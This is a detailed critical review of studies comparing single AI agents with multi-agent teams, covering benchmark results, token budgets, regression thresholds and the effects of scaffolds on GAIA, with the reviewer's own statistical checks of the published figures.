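Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on multi-hop questions, which require several facts in succession. The questions came from FRAMES and the four-step portion of MuSiQue. The prompts included no documents or search tools, so the models had to answer from memory.

Thinking tokens are the ones a model generates while reasoning, before it answers. The single agent could use the whole limit in one call, while the teams had to divide it among their agents:

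- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into steps, one agent handles each step and passes on its result, and a final agent gives the answer.
- **Subtasks:** a planner splits the question into independent parts, which agents solve in parallel.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each work on the whole question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer separately, then criticise each other.
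- **Ensemble:** several agents answer separately, and a judge picks one answer.

The sequential team is the closest match to the single agent, because both work through the question step by step and only the team has to pass messages. Averaged over the four models and two question sets, the accuracies were:

| Thinking-token limit | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 42.6% |
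| Sequential | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.9% | 38.7% |
| Subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 38.3% | 39.9% |
| Roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.8% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble | 28.0% | 33.3% | 37.2% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent was 3 points ahead of the best team. At 10,000, three of the five teams nearly matched it, but they used far more of their budget than it did. With Qwen3 on FRAMES, the single agent used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens and scored 26.3%, while the roles team used 4,850 and scored 27.1%.

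"Equal budgets" in this experiment therefore means equal token limits, as with Anthropic's ten agents. The imbalance favoured the teams, which makes the result more convincing. With the DeepSeek model on MuSiQue, the single agent scored 41.8% using 574 tokens. No team scored above 36.0% at any limit, even with more than four times as many tokens.

The published confidence intervals look too narrow. For Qwen3's single agent on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, the interval runs from 26.0% to 27.1%, but the usual formula for 1,175 questions gives 23.5% to 28.5%. The error analysis allows a better test because it counts the questions on which the single agent and the sequential team disagreed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 questions and only the team on 72. McNemar's test gives

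z = (124 − 72) / √(124 + 72) = 3.7

With Qwen3 the counts were 96 and 60, which gives z = 2.9. With both models, the single agent's advantage over the sequential team is too large to be due to chance. The advantage remained when Tran and Kiela reworded the questions to check for memorised phrasing.

The Gemini team got 124 questions wrong that the single agent got right. In 23 of these, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the team's thinking but never reached the final answer, which is the kind of loss the theory predicts. But the single agent also dropped the correct answer in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right, even though no messages were involved. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which helped when it found a lead the single agent had missed and hurt when it wandered away from the question.

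Teams did better relative to the single agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the main test. On MuSiQue, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. That gap is significant even with a suitably wide margin of error (z of about 2.5). Tran and Kiela then prompted the single agent to look for ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering. This raised its score to 45.5%, close enough to the debate team's that the difference could be chance. Most of the apparent benefit of debate could have come from getting the model to think longer.

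With no limit on thinking, the single agent's lead over the sequential team nearly disappeared. On MuSiQue, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the newest model tested, scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% in the team. For four of the five Gemini versions in this comparison, the gap was at most four questions out of 1,175. In the Gemini results, a single agent did about as well as a team while using less compute. This is a fairer summary than the paper's title, which says that single agents outperform teams.

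### Thinking limits that Gemini did not enforce

Four of the five teams beat the single agent at 100 tokens, which seems to contradict the rest of the table, but much of this is an artefact of how the token limit works. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the sequential team scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%, but Gemini's interface reported an average of 281 thinking tokens for the team and 84 for the single agent. Google describes its thinking budget as a guide that the model may exceed, and each model has a minimum. A team makes several calls, so if each call gets at least the minimum, the total can be several times the limit. At 1,000 tokens, the team scored 1 point lower than the single agent.

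The reported token counts didn't establish how much thinking took place. When Gemini 2.5 Flash worked alone on MuSiQue with a limit of 10,000 tokens, the interface reported 1,687 thinking tokens. The visible thinking was only 251 words, or about 359 tokens, hardly longer than with a limit of 1,000. Tran and Kiela call the reported counts inflated, but the larger number could be accurate if the interface shows only a summary of the thinking.

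The sequential team also produced more visible thinking than the single agent at the same limit. With Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,000 tokens, the team produced about 693 visible tokens and the single agent about 390. The reported counts were instead higher for the single agent, at 816 tokens compared with 644 for the team. Because neither measure is reliable, Tran and Kiela compare systems by the limit they requested. This is reasonable, but it leaves the Gemini comparisons less controlled than those with Qwen3 and DeepSeek, where they could enforce the limit themselves.

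### A weak test of when teams catch up

To test their prediction about degraded records, Tran and Kiela corrupted Qwen3's own thinking text just before it wrote its answer. They either deleted words, masked them, replaced them with random ones or inserted irrelevant sentences.

With 30% of the thinking replaced by random tokens, the single agent led the sequential team 24.3% to 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the team led 22.5% to 20.0%. Masking produced a smaller reversal, while deletion and irrelevant sentences produced none. The direction fits the prediction, but the largest team lead is only 2.5 points, with a z of about 1.5 if the results are treated as independent samples.

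The damage also doesn't closely resemble what happens to a web agent, which usually struggles with a very long record of mostly irrelevant pages and seldom finds random words in its own notes. The closest of the four tests is the one that added irrelevant sentences, and the single agent stayed ahead there even with 30 of them.

### From thinking tokens to web pages

Tran and Kiela limit their claims to reasoning over text and exclude tools. Web research differs from their questions in ways that matter for both the theorem and the token budget.

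The theorem assumes that the single agent's record contains everything the team's messages draw on. If a subagent opens a web page that the single agent never opened, its message contains information that is not in C, and the inequality no longer applies. The theorem still implies that an ideal agent with all the pages in its record would do at least as well as the team, but a real agent may not have room for them.

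A single agent on a long task can lose information just as agents do when they pass messages to each other. When Opus 4.6's record reaches 50,000 tokens, the software summarises it, and the agent continues without any details the summary omits. For tasks this long, the theorem doesn't establish which architecture is better, and the better one will be whichever writes better summaries.

A limit on thinking tokens also doesn't count the pages that a web agent reads. Suppose a single agent thinks for 5,000 tokens and reads 20 pages of 5,000 tokens each, while five agents in a team think for 1,000 tokens each and read 100 such pages in total. Both systems use 5,000 thinking tokens, but the team reads 500,000 tokens of web pages and the single agent reads 100,000. A web experiment with equal thinking budgets could therefore appear fair while heavily favouring teams. Counting every token would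 fix this, though a designer might prefer to match something else, such as the number of steps, as Kim and colleagues did.

Defenders of teams can reply that an equal-token test leaves out their main benefits, one of which is speed. On BrowseComp, Anthropic found that teams of five and ten Opus 5 agents were 5.6 and 5.9 times faster than the single agent with a 10-million-token limit. These figures are calculated from each agent's tokens at fixed processing speeds plus its tool time, counting only the slowest agent in each team. Doubling the team hardly increased the speed. Dividing the same work among five agents can't make it more than five times as fast, so part of the gain probably comes from their smaller individual token limits, which cut off very long searches.

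Teams were also faster at programming. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, a team of five was 2.2 times as fast as a single agent at reaching an average of 60% of hidden tests passed, partly because it used more tokens. In 2025, Anthropic called most coding a poor fit for teams because it offers fewer tasks that agents can do in parallel. That advice now looks dated, at least for users who care more about waiting time than cost.

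The other benefit is that five agents with separate records can hold five times as much text as one, without summarising any of it. This is probably the best argument for teams on research tasks, but a single agent can also hold more text if it saves notes outside its record. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic reports that this raised a single agent's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 67.6% to 72.9%. Sonnet 4.5 gained 6.9 points from the same change, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, gained only 2.2. A claim that teams win by holding more text should therefore be tested against a single agent that can keep notes.

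Whether token use is a confounder also depends on how much a single agent would improve with more tokens. If Opus 5 gains nothing beyond 10 million tokens, more tokens alone could not have produced the team's extra 3.1 points, and the gain is due to the architecture. If the single agent is still improving at 10 million, the team may be ahead only because it used more tokens. Running the single agent with 20 or 30 million tokens on the same questions would distinguish the two cases.

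## The Google and MIT comparison of five ways to organise agents

Giving a single agent more tokens would test whether a team does better only because it uses more of them. Researchers at Google and MIT tried to rule out several such explanations at once by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They used the same models, task prompts and tools throughout, and aimed to give every system the same computing budget. Kim and colleagues released the study in December 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

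### One agent and four kinds of team

The five structures differ mainly in who can send messages to whom:

| Structure | Agents | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | One agent takes every step in sequence |
| Independent | 3 | Each works without messages, and a final step combines their outputs |
| Decentralised | 3 | The agents debate directly with each other for three rounds |
| Centralised | 3 and an orchestrator | The orchestrator assigns work and combines the results, for up to five rounds |
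| Hybrid | 3 and an orchestrator | As in the centralised team, but the workers can also message each other |

The independent team shows what several agents add when they can't communicate. The decentralised team adds direct messages between agents, and the centralised team adds an orchestrator instead. Comparing the centralised and hybrid teams shows whether messages between workers help once there is an orchestrator. These comparisons don't fully isolate each feature, because an orchestrator adds a fourth agent, and the communicating teams work in several rounds while the independent team works in one.

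A configuration is one model in one structure on one benchmark. The first 180 configurations combined five structures, four benchmarks and nine models: three sizes of GPT-5, three Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Testing eight of the models on two more benchmarks brought the total to 260. Newer models now outperform all nine of the models tested.

### Large gains on finance and large losses on planning

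The benchmarks cover financial analysis (Finance Agent), web research on fixed documents (BrowseComp-Plus), office tasks such as email and scheduling (Workbench), crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft), software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench). These are the average success rates, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets:

| Benchmark (tasks) | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
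|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (50) | 34.9% | centralised, 63.1% (+81%) | independent, about 55% (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (100) | 31.8% | decentralised, 34.7% (+9%) | independent, about 21% (−35%) |
| Workbench (100) | 62.9% | decentralised, 66.4% (+6%) | independent, about 56% (−11%) |
| PlanCraft (100) | 56.8% | hybrid, 34.6% (−39%) | independent, 17.0% (−70%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (20) | 52.2% | hybrid, 51.1% (−2%) | independent, 44.4% (−15%) |
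| Terminal-Bench (20) | 34.4% | independent, 35.0% (+2%) | centralised, 27.8% (−19%) |

The last two rows average the nine models in the published results, which include Gemini 3 Flash in place of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The finance and planning results are too large to be noise. Even if testing nine models on the same 50 finance questions gave no more information than testing one, the 28-point gain would have a z of about 2.9. The 9% relative gain on BrowseComp-Plus is only 2.9 percentage points, and its z is about 1.3 even if all 900 attempts by each system are treated as independent.

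The relative change averaged −0.3% across the four teams and six benchmarks. A 95% interval calculated from the 24 averages runs from roughly −15% to +15%. An earlier version of the paper, with four benchmarks, reported an average of −3.5% and an interval of −18.6% to +25.7%. The midpoint of that interval is +3.5%, so the minus sign in the reported average appears to be an error.

An average near zero is a poor guide for choosing a system, since it combines a gain of 28 points on one benchmark with a loss of similar size on another. Only the independent team had a fairly consistent result, doing worst on five of the six benchmarks. Three agents that can't talk to each other should do at least as well as one if each gets a full budget and the final step picks sensibly among their answers. Kim and colleagues gave each agent in a team fewer steps than a lone agent, which may explain the losses,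 and the method of combining answers may also be poor.

### What makes a task suit a team

Kim and colleagues explain the contrast by decomposability, which is how far a task splits into parts that agents can work on separately. They illustrate it with records of individual runs. In one finance run, a single agent searches for news of a merger, then for company filings, and uses its remaining turns to follow leads one at a time without covering enough of the topic. The centralised team assigns news and regulation to one worker, filings to another and the effect on operations to a third, and the orchestrator then combines their findings.

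Crafting in Minecraft doesn't split this way. Each action changes the inventory, and the next action depends on what is left. Giving the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents saves no time, because the crafting agent has to wait for the other two. It may also act on an outdated message. If the token budget is fixed, the messages use up tokens that a single agent could spend on planning.

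This explanation is sensible and fits Anthropic's example of looking up the board members of many companies. But the runs only illustrate it, and nobody measured decomposability before seeing the scores. Kim and colleagues do give each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, and suggest that teams help below about 0.40 and hurt above it. Finance Agent scores 0.407 and PlanCraft 0.419, both just above that threshold, so the score can't explain why performance rose 28 points on Finance Agent and fell at least 22 on PlanCraft. SWE-bench Verified scores 0.255, yet all four teams did worse on it than the single agent.

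The complexity score is also partly circular. One of its three components is how much performance fell when agents worked as a team, and Kim and colleagues calibrated the final score against the teams' results. A proper test would have people rate the decomposability of new tasks before the agents attempt them.

### Unequal turns under a matched budget

The study claims to be controlled mainly because every system had the same maximum number of iterations and the same budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt. But the iteration limits in its appendix differ. A single agent gets at most 10. The decentralised team gets 27, with three iterations for each of three agents in each of three rounds. The centralised team's workers can use 45 over five rounds, not counting the orchestrator's iterations.

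The systems did take very different numbers of turns:

| | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Reported overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Token use implied by efficiency figures | 1× | 1.3× | 2.9× | 3.1× | 4.8× |

Kim and colleagues describe the overheads as extra token use, but the percentages come from the turn counts. The hybrid team averaged 44.3 turns and the single agent 7.2, and (44.3 − 7.2)/7.2 is 515%. Teams could take more turns with the same number of tokens if their members wrote much less per turn. At 4,800 tokens per attempt, a single agent would average about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid team about 110.

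Another set of figures casts doubt on whether the structures used equal numbers of tokens. The paper lists 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 13.6 for the hybrid team. The unit can't be right, since an agent that spends 4,800 tokens per attempt can't succeed 67 times in 1,000 tokens. If the ratios are still meaningful, the hybrid team used almost five times as many tokens as the single agent for about the same success rate. The last row of the table gives the same calculation for each structure. Perhaps the budget counted only reasoning tokens and the efficiency figures counted all of them.

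*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a framework for judging such comparisons, classes the study's computing budgets as only approximately matched. It counts a team's gain as a benefit of communication only if the baseline used at least as many resources as the team, and it treats a team's loss as informative if the baseline used no more. By that rule, the losses on PlanCraft are good evidence against those teams, which had more turns and probably more tokens than the single agent. The finance gain is less secure, and raising the single agent's limit from 10 iterations to 45 would show how much of the 28 points it could recover.

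The runs were also very short by the standards of current web research. A single agent should seldom fill its context window in 10 iterations, so these runs barely test the main argument for using teams on long searches, which is that a single agent runs out of context. The 2.9-point gain on BrowseComp-Plus is therefore weak evidence about teams that search for hours.

### The 45% threshold

Teams may have helped on finance tasks because these are easier to divide than crafting tasks, or because the single agent scored much lower on them. Kim and colleagues favour the second explanation, and conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time.

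The threshold comes from a regression, an equation that predicts each configuration's success rate from 19 terms, including the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, set out the three terms that matter here. Let S be the single agent's success rate and N the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Then

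predicted success = … + 0.250 S + 0.040 N − 0.236 S N

Increasing N by one unit changes the prediction by 0.040 − 0.236 S. The change is positive when the single agent is weak, negative when it is strong, and zero when S = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this value of S to a success rate of about 45%.

The evidence for the last term is weaker than 260 configurations would suggest, because they come from only six benchmarks and results on the same benchmark tend to be correlated. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term's p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105, which is not significant. When they corrected instead for the number of terms tested, it was 0.084.

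The term that does survive both corrections, 0.250 S, has a positive coefficient, so it shows only that systems tend to score well when a single agent scores well. That would be true whether or not the team added anything, but Kim and colleagues present the term as confirmation that the benefit of teams runs out.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule more directly on the two benchmarks added later. For each of eight models on each benchmark, they compared the single agent with the best of the four teams. In 15 of the 16 cases, the result fitted the rule, with the best team winning when the single agent scored below 45% and not winning when it scored 45% or above. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, which scored 65% alone and 70% in the decentralised team.

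Each of these scores comes from only 20 tasks, with a 95% interval of about 20 points either way. Half of the test is easy to pass because it uses the best of four noisy scores. If all five systems were equally good, the best of the four teams would beat the single agent about four times in five by luck, ignoring ties. So it isn't surprising that the best team won in all nine cases below the threshold. Some of those gains are probably real, such as GPT-5-nano's on SWE-bench Verified, where the single agent solved one task and every team solved at least five.

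The seven cases at or above 45% are more convincing, because even the best of the four teams beat the single agent in only one of them. If the single agent is compared with the average of the four teams instead of the best one, the rule is right in 13 of the 16 cases, and all three failures are below the threshold. These data therefore support the warning against adding agents to a strong single agent better than the advice to add them to a weak one.

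Luck in the single agent's score also creates part of the pattern. An agent that gets lucky is more likely to score above 45%, and any team then looks worse beside it. Yang and Shi point out that, for this reason, a gain plotted against its own baseline slopes downwards even if the true gain is constant. In these 16 cases, the average team's gain falls by about 0.48 points for every extra point in the single agent's score. Chance variation on 20 tasks could account for at most about 0.19 points of that fall. Most of the decline is therefore probably real, although a strong agent also has less room to improve.

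The 45% figure is less certain than the decline. A straight line fitted to the 16 cases crosses zero at about 49% if the comparison uses the best team and at about 35% if it uses the average team. The lower figure is probably more realistic for someone who has to pick a team without testing all four.

### Why the threshold should move

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that one number fits all teams. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models a round of discussion with two probabilities. An agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability c, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability e. If a share p of agents start out right, the change after one round is

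(1 − p)c − pe

This is zero at

p* = c / (c + e)

Discussion lowers accuracy when p is above the threshold p* and raises it when p is below. If agents correct 18% of wrong answers and abandon 22% of right ones, the threshold is 18/40, or 45%. If they abandon only 5% of right answers, it is 18/23, or 78%. This calculation is crude because it ignores how many teammates agree, but it shows how a threshold can exist and still depend on the language model, the task and how agents handle disagreement.

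Anthropic's results are consistent with a higher threshold, or with no threshold at all. All five of its single agents scored far above 45%, and the team still did better in every comparison. The teams could use more tokens than the single agents, so the results don't refute a rule that applies when token budgets are equal. They do show that a single-agent score above 45% is a bad reason to rule out a team when the token budget can grow.

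Yang and Shi tested the rule in the opposite direction, on customer-service tasks where a single agent does poorly and a team should have room to help. They preregistered their plan and ran about 7,950 simulated conversations with six models. The team had a database agent, a policy adviser and an orchestrator, which talked to the customer and kept two ledgers modelled on Magentic-One's. They limited the number of tokens each system could write, based on how many the single agent used.

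The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and subject area, and tied in the other. On average it scored 28 points lower, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens.

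This team had a handicap that could explain some of the loss. Its orchestrator planned without seeing the tool descriptions, and the database agent failed to carry out about three quarters of its write orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi designed a fix but did not run it in the full experiment. They also could not establish whether the team's losses grew as the single agent got better, because their estimate of the slope ranged from steeply negative to positive. The experiment is good evidence that a weak single agent isn't enough to make a team worthwhile, but weaker evidence on whether a better-built team would have helped.

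The results also depended on which model played the simulated customer. In the case nearest to 45%, the team tied with the single agent when one model played the customer and scored 10 points higher when another did. This makes the threshold hard to use as a general rule.

### What the regression can predict

The regression also estimates how much the architecture helps predict scores. An equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents has an R² of 0.360 on configurations left out of the fit (its cross-validated R²). Adding the single agent's score and all the measures of coordination raises this only to 0.373. Of the four equations Kim and colleagues compared, the full one has the worst AIC, a score that penalises extra terms.

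The figures don't support the conclusion that architecture hardly matters, since the centralised team gained 28 points on finance and lost 29 on planning. An equation that gives the centralised structure the same effect on every benchmark would put that effect near zero, because the gains and losses cancel out. The full equation allows some effects to vary with the number of tools and the single agent's score, but it has no term for whether a task can be divided. The smaller equation also includes some information about architecture, because the number of agents distinguishes a single agent from a team.

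What the small improvement does show is that these particular measures of coordination add little. They looked much more useful before the last two benchmarks came in:

| | 180 configurations | 260 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| R² with model ability, tools and number of agents | 0.283 | 0.360 |
| R² with all terms | 0.524 | 0.373 |
| Added by the other terms | 0.241 | 0.013 |
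| Coefficient for single-agent score × agents | −0.404 | −0.236 |
| Coefficient for efficiency × tools | −0.267 | −0.096 |

A relationship that holds across tasks shouldn't weaken this much when two tasks are added, so the extra terms had probably fitted peculiarities of the first four benchmarks. Replacing the general ability score with each model's average single-agent result on the six benchmarks raises the full equation's R² to 0.413, still well below the earlier figure.

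The regression also can't separate the effects of the coordination measures. Kim and colleagues measured each one once per structure and used the same value for every model and benchmark, so the number of agents, overhead, message density, redundancy, efficiency and error amplification take only five sets of values between them. With six effects and five structures, many different combinations of coefficients fit the data equally well. The affected coefficients include the one for the number of agents, 0.040, which is one of the two numbers used to calculate the 45% threshold.

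The most widely quoted result is that the equation predicts the best architecture 87% of the time. In the earlier version, Kim and colleagues compared this with 20% for a random choice and 54% for an equation that used only model ability. A harder baseline, which needs no equation, would be to pick whichever structure did best with the other models on the same benchmark. On Finance Agent, that would usually mean the centralised team.

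In a January 2026 announcement on Google's research site, Kim and colleagues described the 87% as covering "unseen task configurations". These unseen configurations came from benchmarks that the equation had already been fitted to. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the equation predicted success rates poorly, so the 87% is of little help to a developer with a new kind of task.

A small test with newer models went badly even on a familiar benchmark. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus:

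| Model | Single agent | Best team | Hybrid team, predicted | Hybrid team, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | centralised and decentralised, 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | decentralised, 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | centralised, 48% | 56% | 40% |

The equation predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three models and was wrong each time. Its predictions were identical for the three models because they have the same general ability score, although GPT-5.2 did about 10 points better than the Gemini models as a single agent. The 45% rule did better here, since the two weaker Gemini models gained 14 points from the best team and GPT-5.2 gained only 3.

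### Errors amplified 17.2 times

The January announcement presents the finding that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams, as evidence that an orchestrator makes a team safer by catching mistakes. On the first four benchmarks, the single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, the centralised team failed 53.7%, and the independent team failed 63.0%, or 1.18 times as many as the single agent. The 17.2 figure therefore cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

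The 17.2 figure comes from an analysis of the text agents wrote during their runs, so it reflects mistakes made along the way, many of which evidently did not affect the outcome. By another measure in the same paper, the independent team's rate of factual errors was only 4.6% higher than the single agent's, while teams that communicated cut the rate by 22.7% on average.

Error amplification doesn't predict success rates on its own either. In the earlier regression, it was not significant by itself (p = 0.441) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.506). In the later version, it is significant only in combination with the single agent's score (p = 0.022, or 0.030 after allowing for the six benchmarks). That result is no longer significant after correcting for testing 19 terms, and it relies on the same five values as the other coordination measures.

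The breakdown of errors suggests that an orchestrator may help agents retain earlier information. Centralised teams left out such information in 8.3% of cases, compared with between 15.8% and 25.2% for the baseline. Hybrid teams misread messages, clashed over assignments or lost track of shared information in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams. More message channels give agents more ways to misunderstand each other, which may be why the hybrid team rarely came first.

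### Larger teams and mixed models

Kim and colleagues extrapolate from their turn counts that teams face a hard limit beyond three or four agents, because messages would use too much of a fixed budget. Their own test of larger teams, with up to nine agents, doesn't show this limit. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's decentralised team peaked at a smaller size.

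The limit may also depend on how agents share information. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents publish findings to a shared store and cite the ones they use. Agents have no assigned work and don't have to wait for one another. The system's performance kept improving up to 128 agents, while the older designs it was compared with showed the same diminishing returns that Kim and colleagues found. The suggested reason is that agents in the older designs have to read a growing number of messages. The four team structures in the Google and MIT study are common, but they don't represent every way to organise agents.

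Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models in centralised teams on BrowseComp-Plus. With all three companies' models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did slightly better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers, by 2 points for OpenAI and 5 each for Anthropic and Google. None of these differences is significant on 100 questions. By contrast, Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.5 that changing the orchestrator mattered far more than changing the workers. Anthropic's orchestrator had to plan much longer searches, so both results could be right for their own conditions.

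### From a universal equation to a selection rule

The claims became more modest as the study grew. The version with 180 configurations called its regression "the first universal equation for agentic systems". The journal abstract describes the 45% threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle" and limits the claim about choosing architectures to tasks within the same domain. The 17.2-fold error amplification and the penalty for tasks with many tools, both prominent in the preprint, no longer appear in the abstract.

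The latest preprint still contains some figures from an earlier version. One table is described as covering all 260 configurations, but the single agent's average success rate is given as 46.6%, which is the average for the original four benchmarks. Including the other two would lower it to about 45.5%. The difference is small, but the regression uses overhead, efficiency and error figures from the same table, and those haven't changed since the four-benchmark version either.

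The journal abstract still gives the threshold's 94% success rate on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench but leaves out that this figure comes from comparing the single agent with the best of four teams. A developer would have to build and test all four teams to make the same comparison, which would make the rule unnecessary.

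## Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, which was not among the six benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used. It tested them in spring 2026 with models that were then recent. With Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold scored 14 percentage points higher than the worst on Level 2 questions if runs that crashed because of an error at Anthropic count as failures. Without those runs, the gap was 28 points, from 56% to 84%.

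### A loop, a team, and a planner with an executor

The simplest of the three scaffolds is a ReAct loop (short for "reason and act"), the basic loop of one agent with its tools.

In the team, a planner with no tools writes a short list of steps, an actor carries them out and submits an answer, and a rater judges whether the answer is correct and in the right format. If the rater rejects it, the planner revises the plan and the actor tries again. In the remaining scaffold, a planner writes one detailed plan and an executor follows it, but no agent checks the executor's answer.

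Starace describes the team as being in the style of Triframe, an existing scaffold. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) explains that in Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before every action, several actors propose actions, and several raters compare them. Triframe then takes the highest-rated action. Starace's team has one actor, and its rater judges finished answers instead of individual actions, so its results may not apply to Triframe.

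The planner's prompt includes an instruction to read the actor's and rater's earlier turns, so the roles seem to share one running record. The team therefore loses little information in messages between roles, but it lacks the extra room for text that separate records provide. By Kim and colleagues' definition, the team is close to a single agent that switches between three sets of instructions.

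The five models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. Each model attempted 139 of GAIA's public questions three times with each scaffold, for a total of 6,255 runs. Of these questions, 53 were from Level 1, 86 were from Level 2 and none were from Level 3.

Starace registered four predictions in advance:

1. The choice of scaffold would change at least one model's Level 1 score by 10 points or more.
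2. More capable models would depend less on the scaffold.
3. The team would beat the loop on Level 2 but not on Level 1.
4. The planner and executor would have an advantage on questions with attached files.

### Scores with and without the crashed runs

These are the success rates in percent. The figures in brackets leave out runs that hit the Anthropic error, which affected only the two structured scaffolds:

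| | Loop | Team | Planner and executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | | | |
| Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 (48.3) | 22.6 (23.4) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 73.0 (78.9) | 73.0 (79.5) |
| Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 76.1 (80.7) | 70.4 (83.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| **Level 2** | | | |
| Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 (50.7) | 22.5 (24.5) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 (74.4) | 59.7 (71.0) |
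| Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 (83.7) | 65.5 (82.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The first prediction held because of Haiku, which scored half as high on Level 1 with the planner and executor as with either of the other scaffolds. Small gaps between the best and worst of the three scaffolds mean little, because noise would separate their scores even if all three were equally good. For GPT-5.5 on Level 1, the gap was 3.8 points, and noise alone would produce a gap of about 4 points on average.

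The third prediction held only in part. On Level 2, the team clearly beat the loop with Haiku (by 11 points) and Opus (by 14), even with crashed runs counted as failures. Sonnet gained 10 points, but its 95% interval just includes zero. With crashed runs excluded, all three Claude models gained between 19 and 28 points. Gemini gained 6 points and GPT-5.5 gained 2, neither distinguishable from zero. On Level 1, the only clear gain was Sonnet's 13 points with crashed runs excluded.

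Much therefore depends on how to treat the crashes. In 314 runs, Anthropic's API returned an error code that the company's own software library did not recognise, and the run ended. Another 34 Claude runs failed for other reasons, such as a prompt that was too long or a content filter that blocked a question about a Michael Jackson lyric. 5,907 of the 6,255 runs finished, including every run with Gemini and GPT-5.5.

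Starace prefers the figures without the 314 crashed runs, arguing that the error had nothing to do with the models' ability. But the crashes were probably not random. They tended to occur after the software had shortened a long record and removed the web addresses in it, and long runs are more likely on hard questions. Excluding the crashes may therefore remove hard questions from the structured scaffolds' scores but not from the loop's.

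On Level 2, the team running Opus lost 43 of its 258 runs this way. Its lead over the loop is 14 points if all 43 would have failed anyway, 21 if they would have succeeded half as often as the other runs, and 28 if they would have succeeded equally often. None of Opus's first attempts hit the error, so comparing only first attempts would avoid the problem, but with only 86 questions the comparison would be less precise.

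### Testing whether scaffolds help some models more

To test the second prediction, Starace fitted two equations to the results. The simpler one assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally. If p is the probability of a correct answer, then

log( p / (1 − p) ) = question + level + model + scaffold

The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The question term lets some questions be harder than others for everyone. The second equation adds eight terms that allow the effects of the two structured scaffolds to differ between the models. The test compares how well the equations fit:

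χ² = 2(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the log-likelihoods of the simpler and fuller equations, which measure how probable the observed results are under each. With the crashed runs counted as failures, χ² is 2 × (2,969.99 − 2,928.51), or about 83. If scaffolds helped all models equally, χ² would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time. The equations overstate the evidence somewhat because a model that fails a question once is likely to fail it again. But even if three attempts gave no more information than one, dividing χ² by three would leave about 28, still above 15.5.

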